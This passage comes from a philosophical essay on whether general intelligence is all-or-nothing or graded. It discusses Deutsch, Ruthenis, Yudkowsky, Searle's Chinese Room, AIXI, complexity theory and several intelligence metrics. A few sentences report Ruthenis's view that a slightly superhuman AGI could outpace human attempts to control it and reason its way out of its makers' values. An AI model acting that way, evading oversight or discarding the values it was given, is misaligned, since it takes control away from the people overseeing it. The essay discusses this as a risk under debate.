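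This reasoning assumes that a system can't be partly general. If generality comes in degrees, a system might be general enough to help with research but not general enough to outwit the people supervising it.

### What Yudkowsky said in 2021

According to Ruthenis, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, think we have only one attempt, as does the researcher John Wentworth. He doesn't claim to speak for them, and he says in a disclaimer that they disagree with some of his framing.

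In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky began a series of written conversations. Ngo thought it might be possible to build an AI that was far better than people at proving theorems but had no goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much different abilities have in common. He pointed out that people have a part of the brain for vision but no "Car Design Cortex", and they design cars anyway. He also said that you can't train a system to be very good at driving red cars without bringing it very close to being able to drive blue ones.

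Yudkowsky distinguished between deep and shallow patterns of problem-solving, and described GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a mass of memorised shallow ones. But he accepted that a shallow system with enough memory and search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. He said his model of intelligence ruled out very little. He also asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, so the conversations are a poor place to look for a complete theory.

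In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo used the phrase "core of general intelligence" for something that Yudkowsky thinks people have and chimpanzees don't. Yudkowsky himself spoke of a system "as generally intelligent as a chimp" and of tasks that might not take "too much general intelligence", which makes general intelligence sound like a matter of degree. He also suggested that systems "often have threshold functions as well as smooth functions inside them". He thought human history had such a threshold in communication or culture, and he expected others in the history of AI, though he couldn't say what they would be.

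In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo expected Yudkowsky to go further and claim that an AI that memorises patterns would need a sharp change in its algorithms before it could reason reliably about new fields. He thought Yudkowsky's main evidence would be that humans had gone through such a change. Ngo doubted that they had, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two species diverged fairly recently.

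### Thresholds on a smooth scale

In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that generality "isn't all-or-nothing". Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, could also be used for chess and Atari video games. They were more general than Deep Blue's, but they couldn't be used to go out and buy milk.

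They also deny that human intelligence is universal, because even the best players can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. Ruthenis would say that this reflects the brain's limited resources, not a lack of generality. In a footnote to his post, he mentions that Yudkowsky sometimes describes possible AIs as "more general" than humans, and he attributes most of their disagreement to wording. But the wording matters, because if one mind can be more general than another, generality has degrees.

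Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they mean by generality with a story about two people new to a town. Alice memorises the way to each shop she needs. Beth learns the map, so she can also find her way to places she has never been. Yudkowsky and Soares think human learning is more like Beth's than mouse learning is, though they admit that nobody has a proper theory of the difference. The story fits the graded view well, because Beth might know the map of only half the town.

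They do expect thresholds. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to some average number of new ones. If that average is 0.99, a thousand neutrons will dwindle to almost none after a thousand rounds. If it is 1.01, they will grow to about 21 million. The physics is the same in both cases, and the average can rise smoothly from one value to the other.

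Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and otherwise look much the same. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that small improvements carried our ancestors past at least one threshold of this kind. The threshold may have involved language, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. They don't know which, so they can't say how close AI is to a similar point. On another page, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they call whatever separates us from chimpanzees a "spark of generality", but also describe ChatGPT as more general than the AIs before it and probably less general than a child.

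So a property can have a threshold without being binary. A chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.99 is closer to running away than one at 0.5, even though both die out, and a reaction at 1.5 grows faster than one at 1.01. Similarly, an animal or a machine could be nearly as general as we are and achieve far less, and another mind could be more general than ours, but Ruthenis has to deny both possibilities.

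The LessWrong wiki's entry on *general intelligence* takes a similar position to Yudkowsky and Soares. It describes a central ability that people have and chimpanzees lack, but adds that people are "not perfectly general". It also warns against reasoning that if no mind can solve every problem, the gap between people and chimpanzees must be unremarkable and there can be no sharp jump for an AI to make. That warning is fair, but it leaves room for a jump without showing that generality is binary. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument doesn't depend on a sharp jump or on binary generality, because they think AI will be deadly if it keeps improving until it surpasses us, whether that happens quickly or slowly.

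### A simple core that nobody has found

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover. His main evidence is the human brain, whose learning methods were enough for people to develop science and technology without anyone to teach them. He expects that once researchers find a comparable method, AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability with little further work. Unlike Ruthenis, he doesn't rely on Turing-completeness. A simple learning method could still work better in a larger brain, so his argument is compatible with generality coming in degrees.

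### How this differs from Deutsch's argument

Ruthenis and Deutsch both think that people can understand anything that can be understood, limited only by speed and memory. Neither thinks that engineers will reach general intelligence by adding one skill after another. They also agree that equally universal minds can differ greatly in what they achieve.

Deutsch and Ruthenis disagree about what the universal ability is for. Deutsch's universal explainer looks for explanations and can question its own aims, while Ruthenis's general intelligence makes plans and needs a goal before it can begin. Either kind of mind would have to do some of what the other does, since planning in a new environment takes understanding, and testing an explanation takes planning. But this difference in emphasis affects what each writer expects from an artificial mind.

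Deutsch thinks a mind that can do this is a person and should have rights. Ruthenis agrees that an AGI would reflect on its values, and this is one reason it frightens him. People sometimes talk themselves out of their kinder instincts, and he thinks an AGI could talk itself out of whatever concern for us its makers had managed to give it.

They also draw different conclusions from the limits of speed and memory. Deutsch expects people to catch up with any AGI that has more of both, but Ruthenis doesn't think we would have time. He believes an AGI only slightly more capable than us could keep ahead of our attempts to control it, even if we could in principle understand all of its thoughts.

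## Does the step from universal computers to universal minds hold?

Deutsch and Ruthenis both begin with facts about machines and end with a claim about what people can understand. Neither sets the argument out line by line, but the part they share comes to something like this:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, apart from its limited speed and memory.
2. Every possible mind is a program that a universal computer could run.
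3. So a human brain could run the program of any possible mind, given enough time and memory.
4. Whoever can run the program of a mind can understand whatever that mind understands.
5. People can extend their speed and memory as far as any other being can.
6. So people can understand anything that any possible mind can understand.

Line 3 follows from 1 and 2, and line 6 follows from 3, 4 and 5, so a critic has to reject one of the assumptions. Line 6 is also only half of the binary view. It rules out minds that understand more than people can, but leaves room for minds that understand less. To exclude those, the argument needs one more assumption:

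7. A mind that can create any explanations at all can create all of them.

Premise 1 requires very little of a brain, since even Rule 110 is universal. The physicist Roger Penrose famously rejects premise 2. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a computer that reasons by fixed, consistent rules of arithmetic can't prove that those rules are free of contradiction. Penrose believes that mathematicians can simply see that they are, and concludes that no computer can simulate a mathematician. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises the usual answer in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Mathematicians as good as Gottlob Frege have been wrong about whether a system was free of contradiction, and if we let the computer make occasional mistakes too, the theorem no longer distinguishes it from a mathematician.

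Someone can accept both premises and still get stuck further down the list.

### Running a program and understanding it

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether the man ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer "no" when asked, because the programmers had given it information about restaurants. Some researchers said that a program like this literally understood the story.

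In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replied with a thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing he can't read and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. When more symbols come in, he follows the rules and passes other symbols out. The people outside call the symbols he receives a story and questions, and the symbols he passes out answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story.

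Searle concludes that no program is ever enough, by itself, to produce understanding. Many people reject that conclusion, but even if they are right, premise 4 may still be false. It fails if a person can carry out a program without understanding what the program is about, and Searle's best-known critics accept that this is possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls their response the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not.

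Suppose the rules come from an alien who understands some physics that we don't. A clerk with a few million years and enough paper could follow the alien's program and write out all the alien's answers without coming to understand that physics.

Searle answers the systems reply by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. A critic can say that two minds now share one brain. Searle finds this hard to believe, because the part of the man that speaks English knows that the stories are about hamburgers, while the other part knows only which squiggle follows which. Who is right doesn't matter for premise 4, because even if the man's head contains something that understands Chinese, he can't tell you in English what the story was about.

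People can also understand something they can't compute, and Deutsch himself gives an example. He told Patel that if the laws of physics included a function that no computer could evaluate, physicists could give it a name and understand its properties without being able to calculate its values. Since computing and understanding are each possible without the other, a theorem about what can be computed doesn't automatically apply to what can be understood.

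Defenders of premise 4 can reply that the clerk example is misleading, because he runs the program as a separate task, whereas a new program could become part of the person. The artificial device in Deutsch's example about love worked because it exchanged signals with the rest of the brain. Engineers could likewise connect the memorised rules to everything else the man knows, so that the Chinese word for hamburger made him think of hamburgers. He would then seem to understand Chinese as well as anyone who learned it as an adult. Even Searle might agree, provided the new parts had the same causal powers as brain tissue. He thinks that brains are machines that understand, and denies only that a program alone can produce understanding.

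This is a good reply, but it changes the premise. The original claim was that people can understand whatever the alien understands, and the new one is that engineers could turn people into beings who understand it. The distinction isn't sharp, since learning calculus also changes a brain. But a student learns calculus with abilities she already has, and a universal explainer is supposed to be able to reach every explanation that way. If we also count what people could understand after someone installed another mind's program in them, we have to do the same for any animal whose brain could have the program installed.

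### The programmable ape

Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could support a human mind. He told Patel that an ape has much less memory than a person and lacks some specialised modules, but he doesn't think people fully use either. While talking to Patel, for instance, he made no use of his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano. He added that putting such a mind in an ape's brain would be highly immoral, because it would create a person in deficient hardware.

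If he is right, we can replace people with apes in the argument. An ape's brain is a universal computer, apart from its speed and memory, so it could run the program of any possible mind. Apes don't build extra memory for themselves, but people could build it for them. By premise 4, apes can therefore understand anything. The same reasoning applies to an office computer that runs only a payroll program. Deutsch holds that apes explain nothing, so he can't consistently use this argument to show that people explain everything.

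He can answer that he never meant the hardware to do this work alone. He told Patel that his reason was twofold, one half about hardware and the other about software. On this reading we should replace premise 4 with something else:

- Human brains already run a program that can reach any explanation, given enough time and memory.

This avoids the problem of the ape, which doesn't run the program, and of the clerk, who is no longer part of the argument. But premises 1 to 3 now show only that human hardware is no obstacle. The rest of the argument depends on the new premise.

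Nobody has proved the new premise, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present. Turing proved that his machine was universal by writing down its table and showing what the machine would do with any description it was given. Deutsch can't do the same for the human program, because by his own account nobody knows how to write it.

Instead, Deutsch challenges anyone who believes in a limit to explain it. He admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble, but said he had a good argument for it, namely that every proposed limit is a bad explanation. Suppose someone says that nobody will ever be able to simulate a human brain. Deutsch thinks they could just as well say that a robot reciting prepared lines had replaced Patel a minute ago. To claim that something is impossible, you have to explain why, as mathematicians did when they proved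 that some questions are undecidable.

This is a fair demand to make of someone who proposes a particular limit, but it is a much weaker reason to think there are no limits. The lack of a proof that a bridge will collapse doesn't show that it can carry every load. The claim that a program can reach every explanation also needs an argument, and a stronger one, because it covers explanations nobody has thought of yet.

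Resting the case on software also makes premise 7 harder to defend. A universal computer can run weak programs as easily as strong ones, so if a program for a partly general mind can exist, a brain could run it. If a full explainer can exist, it is easy to describe a weaker one. We could give the full program a counter that erases all its work after a billion steps and makes it start again. The modified program could still find any explanation that takes fewer than a billion steps to reach. More memory or a faster processor wouldn't help it go further, because the counter limits steps rather than time. Setting the counter to a trillion steps, then a quadrillion, would give us a series of explainers, each at least as good as the one before and none of them universal.

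Deutsch has said that a program isn't looking for explanations if its designer has decided in advance which ideas it can never consider. But this program has no forbidden subjects, and it finds the same short explanations as the full program. He might say instead that neither engineers nor evolution would ever have a reason to produce such a program. That may be true, but premise 7 would then be a claim about which kinds of mind happen to exist, and we would have to test it by looking at actual animals and machines.

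### A universal agent that no computer can run

Universal computation is easy to achieve, so if a universal mind needs something more, it must be a program that is universal in some further sense. In 2000, Marcus Hutter precisely described one such design, AIXI, an idealised agent that could learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate.

AIXI takes turns with its environment. On each turn it chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI doesn't know the environment's rules, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it has seen so far, and drops any program that got something wrong. Simpler programs count for more. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, a rule that comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. AIXI then compares all the plans it could follow, where a plan says what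 to do after every possible observation. The score of a plan is a sum over all the surviving programs:

score of plan = sum of 2^(−length of program in bits) × total reward the program predicts for the plan

AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, sees what happens, and does the whole calculation again.

Suppose AIXI faces two buttons. It has pressed left, right, left, right, and every press has been rewarded. One program, 12 bits long, describes a machine that rewards left and right in turn for ever. Another, 20 bits long, describes a machine that does this for four turns and then rewards only the right-hand button. Both programs fit these results, but the shorter has a weight of 1/4,096 and the longer about 1/1,000,000, so the shorter counts 256 times as much. If these were the only two candidates, AIXI would press left. If that press brought no reward, it would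 drop the shorter program and press right from then on.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent can collect more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, when the average uses these same weights. This result looks like the kind of theorem the binary view needs, but it has some awkward features.

No computer can run AIXI. To weigh up the programs, a computer would need to know which of them eventually produce an output and which run forever without one, and Turing proved that no general method can do this. So AIXI, the agent with the best guarantee, isn't among the possible minds of premise 2.

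A better design can't get around this entirely. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s and always gives an answer, an engineer can build a machine that runs a copy of the program and prints the opposite of each prediction. The machine's output is a computable sequence, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong, however much of the sequence it has been given. So no such program can be a universal learner in the strict sense. There is a sharp line between universal learners and the rest, but all working predictors fall short of it and differ in how much they can learn. If human minds are programs, the argument applies to people as well, although a person could read the machine's plans and understand why every guess was wrong.

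Any two universal computers can compute the same functions, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that two versions of AIXI with different starting weights can differ in whether they ever learn to act well, even if both sets count as universal. An agent might start with so much weight on the idea that any new action leads to disaster that it never tries one and never finds out it was wrong. Researchers can reduce the problem by making the agent explore, but they have to add this to the design.

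Ruthenis's critic counted the modest results of AIXI and its practical approximations against him, but the approximations are a weak test of the idea. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, presented the first version that a computer could feasibly run. Their agent samples possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones, rather than comparing all plans. It also replaces the set of all programs with many simple models that predict what comes next from a limited stretch of recent history, and averages over them using a method called context tree weighting. They reported encouraging results on a variety of test problems that involved chance and hidden information. But an agent that considers only models with a limited memory lacks the universality that was supposed to make the difference, so its modest results don't show that universal planning is useless,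 though they do show how much a designer has to give up to make it run at all.

In the discussion of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis replied that the algorithm needs "a mountain of complexly-formatted data" to work on, which would explain why AIXI's descendants have been unimpressive. The critic pointed out that other animals might then have the same algorithm and merely have less for it to work on, and Ruthenis granted that this was possible. If so, the algorithm doesn't separate people from animals. And if it can do little without knowledge, and knowledge builds up bit by bit, then having the algorithm could be all or nothing while the ability it gives rises gradually.

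### How much does thinking cost?

According to Premise 5, people can always overcome limits on their speed and memory. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need, gives reason to doubt this.

The simplest way to find a program that accounts for some data is to test every program in order of length. Adding one bit doubles the number of programs, so the time needed grows quickly, even for a computer that tests a billion of them every second:

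| Length of program | Number of programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits holds only about twelve characters of ordinary text, and forty trillion years is nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more bits in the same time, and one a million times faster can handle twenty more. Even if every atom in the observable universe were a computer like the one in the table, programs of 1,000 bits, or two lines of text, would take them more than 10²⁰⁰ years.

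Aaronson argues that we have to treat gaps this large as differences in kind. He compares them to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so multiplying two thousand-digit numbers takes about a million. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps could never, in practice, finish a problem of size 1,000. The distinction between efficient and inefficient methods is nearly as robust as Turing's, because it hardly ever depends on the kind of computer, with quantum computers as a possible exception.

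Deutsch accepts that some problems take too much computation to solve, and gave Patel the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Exponential growth in computing time helps his argument in one respect, because it limits every other mind too. An alien with a computer a million times faster than ours would get only twenty bits further down the table. If brute-force search were the only way to think, better hardware would make little difference, and no mind could be much more capable than ours.

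But better methods can make far more difference than better hardware. Aaronson's example is that you can't put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes without putting two in the same hole. A person sees why at once, by counting. Some standard programs for solving logical puzzles try one arrangement after another, and mathematicians have proved that large classes of such methods need an exponential number of steps. A universal computer can run either method, so two systems with the same hardware may differ in speed by an exponential factor because one has an idea that the other lacks. A faster machine won't make up for that difference, so the slower system has to acquire the idea.

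Deutsch would say that people can do this, since universal explainers can have new ideas. But finding an idea can take far more work than understanding it. Most people can check in a few seconds that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but finding those two factors from 1,591 alone takes much longer. Nearly all researchers in the field assume, though nobody has proved, that there are families of problems whose solutions stay easy to check but become hopeless to find as the problems grow. Aaronson also reports a suggestion by the mathematician Gil Kalai that there might be an efficient program that converses as well as a person, but that finding it would take exponential resources. There might also be explanations that we could follow easily once we were given them but have no realistic chance of discovering, even though a universal explainer is supposed to be able to create explanations as well as understand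 them.

People don't think by testing every possibility. Deutsch says they make guesses and criticise them. This avoids the figures in the table, but it loses exhaustive search's guarantee of finding the right answer. Trying only the few programs that seem promising may be quick, but it could miss the right one, which can't happen if you try every program of up to 100 bits. The argument from universality needs a method that is both certain to succeed eventually and fast enough to use, and nobody has shown that one exists.

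Ignoring speed and memory altogether also has a consequence that Deutsch would not welcome. Aaronson supposes that two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next remark beside each. It would be far too big for the observable universe but still finite, so a finite automaton with enough states could use it to converse as well as any person. If amounts of memory never make a difference in kind, a machine that isn't even Turing-universal is our equal in any conversation we could have. Some of Searle's critics reply that such a table wouldn't understand anything, whereas a program that gave the same answers could be compact only by using concepts and reasoning. Aaronson finds the reply interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. If it is right,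 whether something has a mind depends partly on how efficiently it works.

### What a proof would need

The argument does show that if brains are universal computers and minds are programs, no idea is closed to us merely because our brains are the wrong kind of machine. Any barrier must lie in the program we run or in the time and memory needed to run it. This is an objection to the view that an alien could have a special organ for some insight that no addition to our brains could supply.

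The universality of computers doesn't imply that general intelligence is all or nothing. Universal computation is the only ability in this debate for which we have both a proof that a threshold exists and machines that would cross it if they had unlimited memory. Logicians could prove the threshold exists because they had an exact definition of the computable functions and could show that one particular machine computes them all.

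There is no similar definition of the set of all explanations. Deutsch's test, that a good explanation is hard to vary, helps us choose between Demeter's grief and the tilt of the Earth's axis as explanations of the seasons. But we can't use it to determine whether an arbitrary piece of text is an explanation, or what it would explain. Defining the set as everything that can be understood doesn't help either, because we then have to say who can understand it. If we mean people, then people can trivially understand everything in the set. If we mean any possible mind, we need to know what every possible mind can understand, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

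A proof would also need an exact definition of creating an explanation. A very short program can print every possible text in order of length, and it will eventually print every explanation that anyone could write down. It explains nothing, because it cannot distinguish those texts from the nonsense around them. The definition therefore has to include the ability to recognise a good explanation, and nobody has a general procedure for that. Someone would then have to produce the program and show that it can reach every explanation in the set. To prove premise 7, they would also have to show that no other program can reach some explanations and miss the rest, and the explainer with a counter suggests that they would fail.

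Planning is easier to define. We can take the set of all computable environments and measure success by reward, as Hutter did. But no computer can plan as well as his ideal agent, AIXI, in all of them, so a threshold that real systems could reach would have to be lower. We might require 90% of the best possible reward, or a decent plan within an hour. Each threshold is a chosen point on a scale, and a system that just misses it may be almost as good as one that just reaches it.

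According to *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), the idea of general intelligence comes from observing people, as Turing's definition of computation did, but much more loosely, so perhaps nobody can say convincingly that people have it. Definitions of general intelligence also have not converged as definitions of computability did. Deutsch and Ruthenis disagree about what the universal ability is for. Deutsch describes a mind that questions its own aims. Ruthenis's planner does not fit that description well, and AIXI, which pursues whatever reward it is given, fits it even less.

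## Can generality be measured in degrees?

Setting a threshold for good planning requires a scale for measuring it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI, set out the best-known scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed experts' definitions of intelligence, identified the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments as a common idea, and expressed it as a formula.

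### One score for all environments

The set-up is the same as AIXI's, with the added condition that no environment pays out more than 1 in total. The agent's score is a sum over all computable environments:

score of agent = sum of 2^(−complexity of environment in bits) × total reward the agent can expect there

The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

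There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations (Occam's razor). IQ tests often reward the same preference. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 next.

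Suppose there were only three environments, with the invented figures below. The last three columns show how much reward each agent collects.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Learner with longer memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switching buttons pays | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Winning at chess pays | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
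| **Score** | | | **0.001** | **0.128** | **0.141** |

The simple learner records the rewards from each button and usually presses the one with the better record. It can't learn to alternate, because its choice doesn't take into account which button it pressed last. Its score is 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/32 × 0.5, or about 0.128. The chess program comes last even though it plays perfect chess. Legg and Hutter likewise expect Deep Blue to do badly, because it could not exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess.

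Legg and Hutter describe a series of agents, each slightly better than the one before. One learner has a longer memory, and the next also looks two rewards ahead. This helps it in a task modelled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives none but leads to a much larger reward on the way down. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, and they wonder whether we would score much higher than some learning programs, since so much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

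Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) found that building a practical test was not straightforward.

### The choice of reference machine

The score also depends on which universal computer we use to measure complexity. Suppose the computer has the rules of chess built in, so that the chess environment takes only 2 bits to describe, while the two button environments take 6 and 8. The chess program now scores 0.25, and the two learners score 0.016 and 0.018. The chess program has moved from last place to first, although all three agents behave exactly as before.

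Universal computers can simulate one another, so changing the machine increases an environment's complexity by at most the length of a translation program. But even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. In one of their examples, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it receives the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it receives nothing forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, an agent that happens to choose correctly scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001. With similar constructions, they proved that AIXI can score almost zero and that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

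Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their main results unnatural, so sensible choices of machine might still rank most agents similarly. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. But nobody had found a principled way to pick out the natural machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the argument that Occam's razor justifies the weights.

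In the heaven-and-hell example, no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999, so general intelligence would look all or nothing. With the weights in the table, the same formula gives a series of small improvements. A sharp line on this scale, or the lack of one, could therefore be a product of the weights.

### Separating ability from evenness

A single score also doesn't show how an agent earned it. In the three-environment example, an agent that collected all the reward in the first environment and none anywhere else would score 0.125, almost the same as the simple learner.

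Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure an agent's capability and generality separately. They sort tasks by difficulty and plot the share that the agent solves at each level. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is higher the more the agent's successes are concentrated among the easier tasks.

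Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, take a test with the same number of tasks at every difficulty level from 0 to 10. Ana solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Ben solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve half the test and have a capability of 5.

To tell them apart, we calculate the "spread" of their successes:

spread = √(2M − capability²)

M is the area under a second curve, which plots difficulty multiplied by the share solved. For Ana, M is 12.5, so her spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For Ben, M is 25, so his spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. Generality is 1 divided by spread, so Ana's is infinite and Ben's is 0.2. The researchers also use a normalised scale from −1 to 1, on which Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 0. A student who solved only the harder half of the test would get −1.

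Ben scores lower because he fails some easy tasks while solving some hard ones. He may know algebra well but no geometry. A child who could solve every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would match Ana's perfect result. So an agent can be completely general in this sense without being very capable, like an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing else.

### What the generality metric found

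In one study, 496 people attempted a set of 23 mazes. Their average generality was 0.31 on the normalised scale. Some were very general, but about 13% scored below zero, which means they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Ability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to complete series of letters such as a, d, g, j. The difficulty of each series came from a formula based on the length and running time of programs that could produce it. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but failed easy series of other kinds.

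Humans were also the most general group in a test of recognising distorted pictures, ahead of macaques and six artificial neural networks. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells averaged only 0.28 for generality. Their accuracy declined slightly as the list grew, whereas a fixed memory limit should have produced a sudden drop. On another set of tasks, though, some simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

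The psychologist Charles Spearman suggested that general intelligence matters less among more able people. If so, generality should fall as capability rises. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a clear fall in only one of their comparisons, which involved programs that sorted iris flowers by species.

These results show that an agent's ability can be more or less even, but most of the tests covered only one kind of task. The programs in a 2005 chess tournament had an average generality of 0.73, which measures how evenly they did against weak and strong opponents, not whether they could do anything except play chess. To compare general intelligence in the usual sense, researchers would need a very wide range of tasks and a common measure of difficulty for all of them.

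### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. He thinks it is a mistake to measure skill instead. A measure of this efficiency has to take into account the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differed from anything it had encountered before.

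Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. They would score the same on a test of how well they play, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided both started with the same knowledge. If the programmers had written good tactics into the first program, much of the intelligence behind its play would be theirs.

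His example of skill without generality is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, but within days of its public release, less skilled players found ways to beat it reliably. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet divides the ability to cope with new situations into levels:

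- **None:** a noughts-and-crosses program that has worked out every position in advance never meets anything new.
- **Local:** a program trained on many photos of cats and dogs can sort photos it hasn't seen.
- **Broad:** a robot can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee.
- **Extreme:** a person can take on an entirely new kind of task that has only abstract features in common with earlier ones.

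He thought in 2019 that only humans, and possibly some other species, had reached the last level. Universality could be added as a further level, covering any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe, but he doesn't consider it a reasonable goal for AI. He says even human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, because we judge it by tasks that fit within human experience.

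Chollet describes the levels as parts of a spectrum that AI has been slowly moving up, and systems on the same level can still differ in how efficiently they learn. This counts against treating the step from broad to extreme as a universality line. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes from his definition that general intelligence is a scale, not a binary property. Because the definition is based on efficiency, which is a quantity, that conclusion follows almost immediately, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks the definition leaves out what matters.

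Some critics think Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency leaves something out. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, to put his definition into practice, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure an aptitude for one type of puzzle.

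### The no-free-lunch theorem

If being general means being good at everything, David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem seems to show that nothing can be general. The theorem implies that any two methods of searching for the best solution do equally well when we average their results over every possible problem.

Suppose, for example, that each of four boxes may or may not contain a coin, and you want to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. Of the 16 possible arrangements, 8 have a coin in the first box you open, whichever box you choose. If it is empty, half of the remaining arrangements have a coin in the next box you try, and so on. No order of opening the boxes is better than any other, because you learn nothing about the other boxes by opening one.

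The theorem depends on every arrangement being equally likely. Suppose instead that coins always fill either the two boxes on the left or the two on the right. If the first box is empty, you should try the third box next, not the second. A method that uses this pattern will beat one that works from left to right.

Chollet makes the same point about the real world, whose laws of physics make some problems far more likely than others. One system can therefore be better than another at nearly all the problems that ever arise. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because the measure gives simple environments more weight.

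The theorem doesn't help the graded view either. If we averaged performance over every possible problem with equal weight, a person would do no better than a rat or a coin toss, and nothing would have more general intelligence than anything else. The theorem also doesn't refute Deutsch, because nearly all the problems in that average have no pattern for a universal explainer to explain.

### LeCun and Hassabis

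In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether people are general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun told a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He gave chess as one example, saying that we are terrible at it compared with computers because we lack the speed and memory to search through enough moves.

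Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests, but said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

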